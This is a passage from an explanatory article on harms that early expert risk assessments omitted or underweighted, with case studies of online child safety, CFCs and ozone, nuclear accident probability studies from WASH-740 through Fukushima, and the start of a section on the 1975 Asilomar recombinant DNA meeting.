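# Risks that early expert assessments of new technologies left out

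## What it means for an assessment to leave out a risk

Governments, companies and scientific bodies often ask specialists to set out the harms a new technology might cause. Such an expert assessment may be a commissioned report, a conference statement or a calculation of accident rates. It influences which dangers researchers study next and which rules legislators write. Some assessments have missed harms that later mattered a great deal, and some have warned of harms that never occurred.

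In 2008 a working group of 50 US state attorneys general asked the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, made up of internet companies, child-safety groups and academics, how far technology could protect minors online, mainly on social network sites. The summary of its final report, *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), lists three dangers, which are sexual solicitation, harassment and bullying, and exposure to problematic or illegal content. The summary does not mention compulsive use or design that keeps children scrolling.

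In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too. Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". A verdict on one person's injuries does not settle the science of social media and mental health, but it shows how far the argument had moved from the three dangers of 2008.

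Even careful specialists, like those on the task force, can correct one exaggerated fear and still leave out another harm. In *Online Threats to Youth*, a draft of the literature review behind the report, Schrock and boyd (2008) described a "moral panic" over social network sites that was out of proportion to the data, and tried to correct it. They framed the review around the risks they considered most prevalent: solicitation, harassment and problematic content. Most of the existing research concerned the same three topics.

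Could people have seen the omitted harm at the time if they had looked? And do assessments repeatedly leave out the same kinds of harm? If they do, the pattern might suggest what current lists of risks from artificial intelligence lack. Otherwise, the evidence for expert blind spots may be little more than a collection of memorable misses, since people retell failures more often than successes.

### Five ways for a harm to go missing

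An assessment sometimes leaves out a risk because nobody has thought of the harm. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air, wrote in *Nature* that they posed "no conceivable hazard" (Lawrence Hall of Science, *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*). CFCs were then common in aerosol cans and seemed too unreactive to hurt anyone. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, putting almost all life on land at risk (Schummer 2020, *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*).

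No procedure can guarantee that an assessment includes every risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) compares a decision about a new technology to entering an unexplored jungle. The explorer knows about the tigers and snakes but can only guess at the odds of meeting one, and the jungle probably also holds dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson offers some informal signs that unknown dangers deserve weight: the phenomenon is new, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, it disturbs a complex system in balance, and the outcome of acting is more uncertain than that of not acting. CFCs fit this description rather well. The stability that reassured Lovelock also allowed the gases to persist and spread, so there may have been grounds for caution even before anyone had named the harm.

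People can also fail to imagine a risk because they look for harm in too few situations. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines 35 papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had begun to require statements of social impact. Some of the papers discussed harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster. Others treated theoretical work as exempt from the exercise. The sample is small, but it shows how people who have been told to look for harms can still miss harms to ordinary individuals.

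A scope exclusion is different because the organisers know about the harm and deliberately leave it out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The narrower scope was meant to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Dividing the work this way may be sensible, but it fails if nobody else takes up the excluded harm or if readers mistake a partial list for a full one.

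Assessors may also list a harm but underestimate it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s came to determine an erroneous limit for safe exposure. The paper gives this as an example of what happens when a few experts dominate a field.

In other cases somebody outside the assessment knows about the harm, but the assessors never hear of it or are not persuaded. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls these "unknown knowns" and separates them from surprises that nobody knew about and from events that people dismissed as too improbable. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a data engineer whose software converts addresses into map locations and, in doing so, feeds the demographic make-up of neighbourhoods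 into risk scores. The engineer regards the step as routine data work, so the people responsible for fairness never hear of it. In Rowland's case, people heard the warning but resisted it. According to EDF, an American environmental campaign group, academic chemists largely shunned Rowland for years, and a trade magazine accused both researchers of working for the KGB.

Finally, regulators may fail to act on a harm that a study has found. According to the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century and confirmed its potential scale two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. That delay is a serious failure, but it isn't an omission by the assessors, because they had identified the risk.

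The same harm can move between these categories over time. Ozone depletion was an unimagined harm in 1973, but an assessment of CFCs that left it out in 1975 would have been ignoring a published warning. A claim that an assessment left out a risk should therefore say when the assessment was written.

### How the measure changes what mattered

Anyone who says that an assessment missed the harm that "mattered most" has already chosen a way to measure harm. Suppose, for example, that a country adopts a new kind of home battery, and four things go wrong over the next twenty years.

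| Harm | Deaths | Cost | People whose lives it disrupts | Political effect | Can people repair the physical damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fires, a few each month | 600 | $3 billion | 10,000 | Slight | Yes |
| One national blackout | 40 | $25 billion | 20 million | An official inquiry | Yes, within weeks |
| Solvent leaking into groundwater | 90 | $6 billion | 300,000 | Local protests | Not for centuries |
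| One explosion at a school | 12 | $50 million | 800 | The government falls and sales stop | Yes |

The fires rank first by deaths and last by political effect, and the school explosion is the reverse. The blackout ranks first by both money and disruption, while the groundwater damage ranks first only by irreversibility. An early assessment that covered only fires and blackouts would have caught the worst harm by three of these five measures (deaths, money and disruption). Critics could still fairly say that it missed the explosion, which brought down a government, and the groundwater damage, which nobody can undo.

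The same is true of real comparisons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. It compares these with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. By these estimates, coal caused far more deaths, yet nuclear power is the one that remains sharply controversial and widely feared.

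The choice of measure also affects an assessment before anything has gone wrong. Analysts commonly multiply the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill. Hansson points out that this makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people equal to a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10, at one expected death each, although there are moral reasons to treat one as worse. The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. An assessor who counts expected deaths will give little weight to a harm that ruins livelihoods or institutions without killing anyone.

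Diffuse harms, which are spread thinly over many people or a long time with no single event to mark them, are hard to judge by almost any measure. The battery fires, for example, kill fifty times as many people as the school explosion but never become a national crisis. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a general pattern in which the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to arrive late and fall on everyone.

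### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known explanation of why early assessments fall short comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to say which changes to make. Those effects emerge only as people buy the technology, build businesses on it and adjust their habits. By the time the harm is plain, so many interests depend on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

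There are good reasons not to accept the dilemma in its strongest form, which would excuse nearly every omission on the grounds that nobody could have known in time. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, show that it rests on separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and they note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The 2008 task force's review, for example, could count as late because minors had already widely adopted social network sites, or as early because it came before the lawsuits of the 2020s.

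A new technology can also carry old risks. A novel engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel releases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades to cases like this, where harm travelled through familiar flows of energy and material. Regulators still tended to act late, though not out of ignorance. The cases were harder when the mechanism of harm was new to science, as with ozone, or when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology. The article's examples include the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents. If this account is right, early assessments should miss risks that involve new mechanisms or human behaviour more often than risks whose physics and chemistry are familiar. Historical cases could contradict this prediction, which makes it more useful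 than the dilemma alone.

The dilemma also barely accounts for knowledge that someone has but that doesn't reach others. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* makes this criticism, arguing that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining what produces it. Waiting would not have helped anyone else discover what the data engineer already knew.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to prefer technologies they could correct, meaning those with several available alternatives, low sunk costs and small units rather than a few enormous ones. This approach gives up some economies of scale, but an incomplete list of harms does less damage because the society that relied on it can still change course.

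### The foresight test and four questions

A harm tends to look obvious once it has happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias, so the outcome alone cannot show that assessors should have listed the harm. An omission passes the foresight test if someone had stated the harm in print by the time of the assessment. Lovelock's 1973 remark fails the test because Molina and Rowland published a year later.

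An earlier published warning is weaker evidence than it may seem that assessors should have included a risk. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", supposedly a new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life on the planet. Polywater turned out not to exist. Hansson observes that if scientists had heeded the letter and stopped their experiments, they might never have found that out. Publications from any period contain bad warnings as well as good ones, and assessors cannot give them all equal weight. A warning shows that people could have thought of the harm, but whether assessors should have believed it depends on how specific it was and what evidence came with it. Failing to find a warning doesn't prove that none existed, since it may be in a journal that nobody has checked.

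Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and social media all have a written record long enough to answer the same four questions:

1. What did the sponsors ask the assessors to do?
2. Which harms did the assessors list, and how much weight did they give each one?
3. What happened afterwards, and by which measure did it matter?
4. Does the omission pass the foresight test?

What the sponsors asked for is easy to overlook, but it can change the verdict on an assessment, because some of the responsibility for a missing harm may lie with whoever wrote the question. The attorneys general asked how far existing technology could address online dangers they already had in mind, not for a list of every way a social network might harm a child.

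### Harms that precautions prevented

Predictions that did not come true need as careful a reading as omissions, because a warning can prevent the harm it describes. If an assessment warned of a disaster that never happened and left out a harm that did, that alone does not show that the experts worried about the wrong thing.

A sound warning can look overblown when precautions prevent the harm, as the ozone case shows. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above the Antarctic was 60 per cent below earlier levels for part of the year. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for CFC emissions to fall by half by 1999, and governments then moved to a complete ban, with production to end by 1996, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*. The damage that scientists measured before the controls took hold supports the prediction of 1974, even though the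 catastrophe did not follow. Polywater, by contrast, was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the harm did not occur and would not have occurred even without precautions.

Many cases lack such evidence. In the 1970s some biologists feared that recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. Scientists paused the work, tightened laboratory safety and resumed, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether this was due to good management or luck, because nobody knew enough about the original danger to tell. Evidence could still make one explanation more likely, for example if laboratories relaxed the rules and nothing happened, or if accidents occurred where the rules had never applied.

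Precautions can also reduce one harm but cause another. After the 2011 Fukushima reactor failures in Japan, authorities evacuated the surrounding communities, which helped keep the public's exposure to radiation very low. But the evacuation itself killed some ill and elderly people. An assessment that counted only deaths from radiation would have left out those caused by the evacuation.

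## Nuclear power: accident studies compared with the accidents

A nuclear power plant makes steam with the heat from splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, so water must flow over the reactor core long after a shutdown. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. American officials began estimating the effects of such an accident in the 1950s, before one had happened at a commercial plant. Their studies from 1957 to 1978 can be compared fairly directly with the accidents that followed.

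### Damage estimates without a probability

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory completed WASH-740 for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress wanted the study because it was considering a law on compensation for reactor accidents, as Wellock explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). The analysts imagined that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, failed. They estimated that this accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

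The AEC had no way to calculate how often a major reactor accident might happen, so it polled experts and settled on odds of around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016) reports that some experts refused to give any number because doing so would encourage the belief that the odds could be calculated.

In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee pressed the AEC to update WASH-740. One member expected lower estimates because newer plants had better safety systems, but newer reactors were also larger and held more radioactive material. The estimated worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists these figures beside the originals.

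The AEC then hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to show how unlikely the disaster was. One calculation used the short operating record of existing reactors, which was enough to show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. In a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two a year. Another calculation combined expert judgement with data on failed parts, and put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. Regulators considered the estimates useless. Bartel reports that the AEC traced the large error to accidents in which one cause disables several safeguards, so the agency knew in the 1960s about a weakness that would matter at Fukushima in 2011.

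The AEC decided not to publish the update, partly because of its flaws and partly because of how the public might react. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it in 1970, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. By 1973, a lawyer for antinuclear groups was threatening to sue, and the AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release the update.

WASH-740 described a worse accident than any that has occurred, at least by early deaths. But this was a worst case, not a forecast, and without a credible probability, neither supporters nor opponents of nuclear power could say how much it should worry anyone.

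### How analysts build an accident rate

Congress abolished the AEC while the promised study was under way, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day. It took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

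One senior official at the AEC, which sponsored the study, thought it would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. He also added a section comparing the risks of reactors with everyday risks, which became the executive summary.

WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, reduce the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In practice analysts work roughly as follows:

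1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a leaking pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one occurs.
2. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Every path through the tree is a possible accident.
3. To find the chance that a safety system fails, they draw a fault tree. It starts from the failure and works back to broken parts and human mistakes. Where several things must all go wrong, the analysts multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Where any one of them is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small.
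4. They multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along each path, then add up all the paths that end with damage to the reactor core. The total is the core-damage frequency.
5. A fuller study goes on to estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

A hypothetical reactor springs a small leak once in 500 years of operation. Either of two pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails one time in 100. The pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, and operators misread the situation and switch the pumps off one time in 100.

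| Causes in the fault tree | Chance that cooling fails after a leak | Core-damage frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps break independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 million per year |
| The same, plus loss of the shared power supply | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 450,000 per year |
| The same, plus operators switching the pumps off | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 45,000 per year |

The reactor is the same in all three rows. An analyst who left out the power supply and the operators would report a rate more than 100 times too low, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. A psychology experiment with incomplete fault trees for a car that won't start suggests that readers might not notice the omission either.

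WASH-1400 produced results that surprised its own team. When the AEC approved the full study in May 1973, Rasmussen had offered a rough estimate of one in a million per year for a meltdown with serious health effects. Wellock describes this estimate as based more on judgement than method, since the team had done little fault-tree work by then. The 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at about one in 17,000, and the final version put it at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one accident every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, and much less from the giant pipe breaks that had worried regulators.

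The study also found that most meltdowns would do far less harm than people had feared. In 1973 experts had expected meltdowns to be much rarer than the study later suggested, while the public had been hearing of 45,000 deaths. A formal list of failures corrected both impressions, which is evidence that expert assessment can reveal risks as well as hide them.

The executive summary was more reassuring, putting an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The motor vehicle figure came from a long record of crashes, but no meltdown of the kind WASH-1400 described had yet happened.

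### What the Lewis review faulted

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that WASH-1400 gave a misleading impression of certainty and completeness. The NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the study's method and recommended using it more widely. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that WASH-1400 had greatly understated their margin of error.

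The particular hazards the reviewers complained about were mostly ones that WASH-1400 had listed but, in their view, might have dismissed too easily. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added a negligible amount to the total risk, but the reviewers were not convinced.

In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, cables burned for seven hours at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. The final report added an estimate of the risk from such a fire, but Siu and colleagues call the analysis cursory. In 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, had already named an electrical fire among the events that could disable several backup systems at once.

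The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) also covered common-cause failures, in an appendix that calls them "common mode failures". The review group thought the treatment inadequate, so this was another risk that the study considered but gave too little weight.

Bartel lists two further criticisms from the review. The assumptions about evacuation were unrealistically optimistic, which could have made the estimated death toll too low. The analysts also considered only accidents that began while a plant was running at full power, so the study left out those that begin at low power or during a shutdown for maintenance. According to Siu and colleagues, a French study published in 1990 found that the risk in those conditions could, in some circumstances, be comparable to the risk at full power.

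Some errors in WASH-1400 overstated the risk. The study took little account of operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they did at Browns Ferry, and many of its numbers included cautious regulatory assumptions. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more confident than the reviewers about the overall effect. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the results understate the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and more likely overstate it.

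Later studies give a rough idea of how much the missing hazards mattered. By the mid-1990s American plants had completed assessments that added fires, earthquakes and other external events. Siu and colleagues use these to calculate a total of about one accident per 100 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, twice the rate in WASH-1400. The comparison is loose because both the plants and the methods had changed, but the difference is within the factor of five that WASH-1400's summary gave as the uncertainty in its probabilities. This suggests that the neglect of fires and earthquakes was a real fault but didn't make the average figure wildly wrong.

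In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary but still supported greater use of probabilistic risk assessment (NRC 1979). Newspapers paid more attention to the withdrawal, and the study's influence seemed to be over.

### Three Mile Island: a warning that regulators had not used

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to the plant's secondary cooling system stopped, and a maintenance mistake kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose inside the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and the fuel began to melt.

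Regulators had concentrated on a different accident, the sudden break of a very large pipe. This was the most demanding of the official "design-basis" accidents that designers had to prove a plant could survive. Such a break empties the reactor quickly and lowers the pressure, so automatic pumps can flood the core with large volumes of water. After a small leak the pressure stays high, and the plant needs pumps that can force in smaller amounts of water against it. Operators also have more time to misunderstand what is happening.

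WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues warned that the NRC's researchers and regulators had not adequately reflected this finding in their priorities. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than seven months later. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, had argued in the 1960s that the official design accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious.

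WASH-1400 did not predict the Three Mile Island accident exactly. It had analysed the Surry plant in Virginia, whose reactor came from a different manufacturer. The team had not identified the valve to watch at Three Mile Island, or found a sequence in which operators switched off necessary pumps after misreading an instrument. But the study had pointed to the right class of accident and had predicted that the containment would hold after severe core damage, as it largely did. The main failure was that the assessors' findings did not sufficiently influence the people who set the NRC's priorities.

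The accident restored the reputation of risk assessment. Investigating commissions called for more use of it, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important to licensing and inspection. WASH-1400 had also identified the loss of all alternating-current power, known as a station blackout, as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

### Chernobyl and the reactors outside the study

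The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 is a poor test of WASH-1400 because the study covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then common in the United States. Chernobyl's RBMK design arranged its fuel and cooling channels differently and lacked the kind of containment building that had limited the release at Three Mile Island.

In 1983 B. A. Semenov, head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote that the Soviet design's many separate cooling circuits made a serious loss of coolant "practically impossible". In an essay that forms most of The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), the physicist M. V. Ramana quotes this remark as an example of misplaced confidence. It was, although the accident began with a surge of power rather than the loss of coolant that Semenov had discounted.

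Ramana notes that analysts usually attribute the severity of the Chernobyl accident to the missing containment and to the reactor's behaviour at low power. Eight years before the accident, the Lewis group had criticised WASH-1400 for ignoring accidents at low power. The group was right that analysts were leaving out such accidents, but its criticism was not a prediction of Chernobyl, since the American reactors did not share the Soviet design's instability.

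### Thirteen generators and one wave at Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows most clearly how the assumption of independence can fail. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, works through an example using the site's 13 backup diesel generators. Suppose each one has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and suppose the failures have nothing to do with each other. The chance that exactly 12 of the 13 fail is

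13 × (1/10)¹² × (9/10) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 85 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

The error is to multiply the generators' individual failure probabilities when a single wave can flood them all. If such a wave came once in 1,000 years (an invented figure), the site would lose its generators at least that often, however well the staff maintained them. A fourteenth generator on the same low ground would barely help, but one on a hill might, because the wave would not reach it.

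Raju's calculation is deliberately simplified. Analysts know about common-cause failure and include terms for it, so no professional assessment had put the risk at one in 85 billion. Ramana argues that these corrections are often inadequate. The assessment of the EPR, a newer European reactor, estimated that core damage following a total loss of outside power would occur once in 12 million years. Ramana attributes this low figure to an assumption that the other failures happen essentially at random. At Fukushima, a single event knocked out both the outside power and the backup cooling.

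The plant's real assessments had a more basic gap, because they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had estimated the chance of core damage at about one in a million per reactor per year at full power. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), Japanese studies of this kind covered only "internal events", or failures that began inside the plant. Analysts did consider a station blackout, but they studied one reactor at a time and assumed that it could draw electricity from its neighbour. Units 1, 2 and 3 could not do so after the tsunami, and all three melted down.

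This was a scope exclusion, and it easily passes the foresight test. Japanese civil engineers had published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in 2002 and drafted a probabilistic version in 2009. The Asia-Pacific Journal reports that local politicians said they had repeatedly warned the company about tsunamis. The site had protection against waves of up to 5.7 metres, but the tsunami was about 15 metres high. Japan had no guidelines for including tsunamis in a probabilistic risk assessment, so people who knew about the hazard had no settled way to count it in the plant's risk estimate.

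*Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares current risk estimates for 11 Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same general type and generation. For accidents that start inside the plant, the average estimate was about one in 400,000 per year for the Japanese reactors and about one in 42,000 for the American ones. Neither equipment added after Fukushima nor the dates of the studies fully explained this tenfold difference. The paper concludes that the low figures partly reflect choices about data and modelling, and should not be used as direct measures of safety. For many Japanese plants, the newer estimates are higher than those of 2004, which suggests that the earlier models were too favourable.

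### Does the accident record contradict the estimates?

Raju counts eight reactors that suffered core damage in commercial service up to the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. By then the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). That makes about one damaged core per 1,900 reactor-years.

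| Assumed rate of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.76 |
| 1 in 1 million (Fukushima's own assessment) | 0.015 |
| 1 in 1.4 million (Areva's estimate for the EPR) | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 million (Indian operator's figure for a Russian design) | 0.0015 |

The actual total was eight, or six if Fukushima's three reactors count as one accident. Raju argues that counting them separately is correct for a rate per reactor, because all three also contribute to the years of operation. But counting them once is fairer for a test that assumes independent accidents, since one tsunami caused all three. Even the total of six suggests that the estimates were too low, because if accidents struck independently at WASH-1400's rate, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000.

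Raju disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers and operators now quote. Raju concludes with near certainty that the rate is not as low as one in 10 million, and finds that this holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies greatly between regions.

The table is only a limited test of WASH-1400. WASH-1400 studied two American reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom, and extended the results to about 100 similar plants. The world count also includes French gas-cooled reactors and Soviet designs. Four of the eight damaged reactors, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, belonged to the broad types that WASH-1400 covered, and the Fukushima plants had the same kind of containment as Peach Bottom. But Japanese sites faced a tsunami risk that Peach Bottom, which is inland in Pennsylvania, did not.

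Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to dividing accidents by reactor-years at all, because doing so treats plants as interchangeable and unchanging. Estimated core-damage rates differ by more than a factor of ten even among American plants of one general type. Owners have also modified plants after accidents and in response to risk assessments, so a meltdown in 1979 may reveal little about the same plant today. The NRC staff therefore prefer plant-by-plant models for regulatory decisions, but accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when there is a large gap between models and history.

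The reply has some merit, although it comes from an agency that depends on the models. Restricting the count to American water-cooled reactors removes much of the variety among reactors and leaves one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate implies 0.19 expected accidents in that time and a 17 per cent chance of at least one, so a single accident is no great surprise. Siu and colleagues calculate that the American record fits rates from about one in 1,250 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and WASH-1400's figure lies well inside that range. The record therefore doesn't refute the estimate, though it can't confirm it with any precision.

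About 40 years after WASH-1400, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in a remark quoted by Bartel that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This is one participant's view, and it fits poorly with the review's criticisms about earthquakes and low-power operation. It is more persuasive for failures that start inside an American plant. Industry claims of one in a million or less have proved much less accurate, especially where analysts left out hazards from the sea.

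### Harms outside the accident models

So far the comparison has covered only damage to reactors. A study can estimate meltdowns accurately but miss much of what a meltdown does to people, or what happens to a country that builds fewer reactors.

Lewis and colleagues credited WASH-1400 with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers, genetic defects, thyroid damage and contaminated land, but noted that the study had not displayed these prominently among its findings. The best-known graphs in its summary showed only deaths soon after an accident. Projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl far outnumber the early deaths, so similar graphs for that accident would have left out nearly all of the expected toll.

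WASH-1400's summary left deaths caused by evacuation out of its list of health effects, which named injuries, cancers, genetic effects and thyroid illness. It counted the cost of relocating people under property damage. In the study's model, evacuation reduced people's exposure to radiation, and the reviewers objected that the analysts had made evacuation look too easy.

Deaths caused by evacuation turned out to be a large part of the harm at Fukushima. Japanese authorities have certified more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture as related to the 2011 disaster, a category that covers people who died from the strain of displacement or from interrupted medical care. The total includes people who lost their homes to the earthquake and tsunami as well as those who fled radiation, so it is an upper limit on the deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation. The 1975 summary left this harm out,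 so this comparison counts it as an omission rather than an underweighted risk. Whether the summary should have listed it depends on whether anyone had warned in print by then that moving frail patients in a hurry could kill them.

Mental illness was also missing from the summary's list. In 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that severe, short-lived mental stress had been the accident's most serious health effect. Assessors in 1975 could argue that no commercial accident had yet revealed the problem, but any who left it out after 1979 were ignoring an official finding. In 2005 a forum of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine described mental health as the largest public health problem created by Chernobyl. The causes included resettlement, the loss of livelihoods and lasting fear of radiation.

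Cost overruns were outside the question the AEC had asked, and leaving them out was reasonable because a study of accidents would not normally forecast construction costs. Manufacturers sold some early plants at fixed prices below cost, and the designs then grew larger while regulators kept ordering changes, including 64 required upgrades at one plant by 1976. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In financial terms, cost overruns may have done more to limit nuclear power than any release of radiation in the United States.

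Leaving out the harm from burning coal instead is harder to excuse on grounds of scope, because WASH-1400's summary was meant to put nuclear risk in perspective. It compared reactor accidents with air crashes, dam failures, hurricanes and other sudden events. Coal smoke kills slowly, not through accidents, so its deaths did not fit this comparison. WASH-1400 acknowledged part of this difficulty in a footnote, which said that comparable data on the long-term health effects of non-nuclear events were not available. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government assess the risks of other ways to generate electricity, so specialists at the time could see the gap.

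Measured by deaths, that gap may matter more than all the others. By the estimates in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which counts nuclear power as a success of risk control, one year of coal-fired electricity in the United States caused more than three times as many deaths as the projected cancers from Chernobyl. Extra reactors would have prevented only some of these coal deaths, since they would sometimes have replaced gas plants or dams instead. Estimating how many would have required a model of the whole electricity system, but the AEC had commissioned a model of only a reactor.

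## Recombinant DNA: what the 1975 Asilomar meeting excluded

The molecular biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 largely chose their own question, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had decided what its reactor studies should cover. Much of the later criticism concerns how narrowly the biologists defined that question. They met to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it each time it divides, so a laboratory can grow as much as it needs.

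### A pause that the scientists called themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. SV40 could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and some scientists worried that it might cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to object, as Matthew Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues.

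By 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had made the technique much easier. Scientists began phoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they often had not thought about the dangers at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

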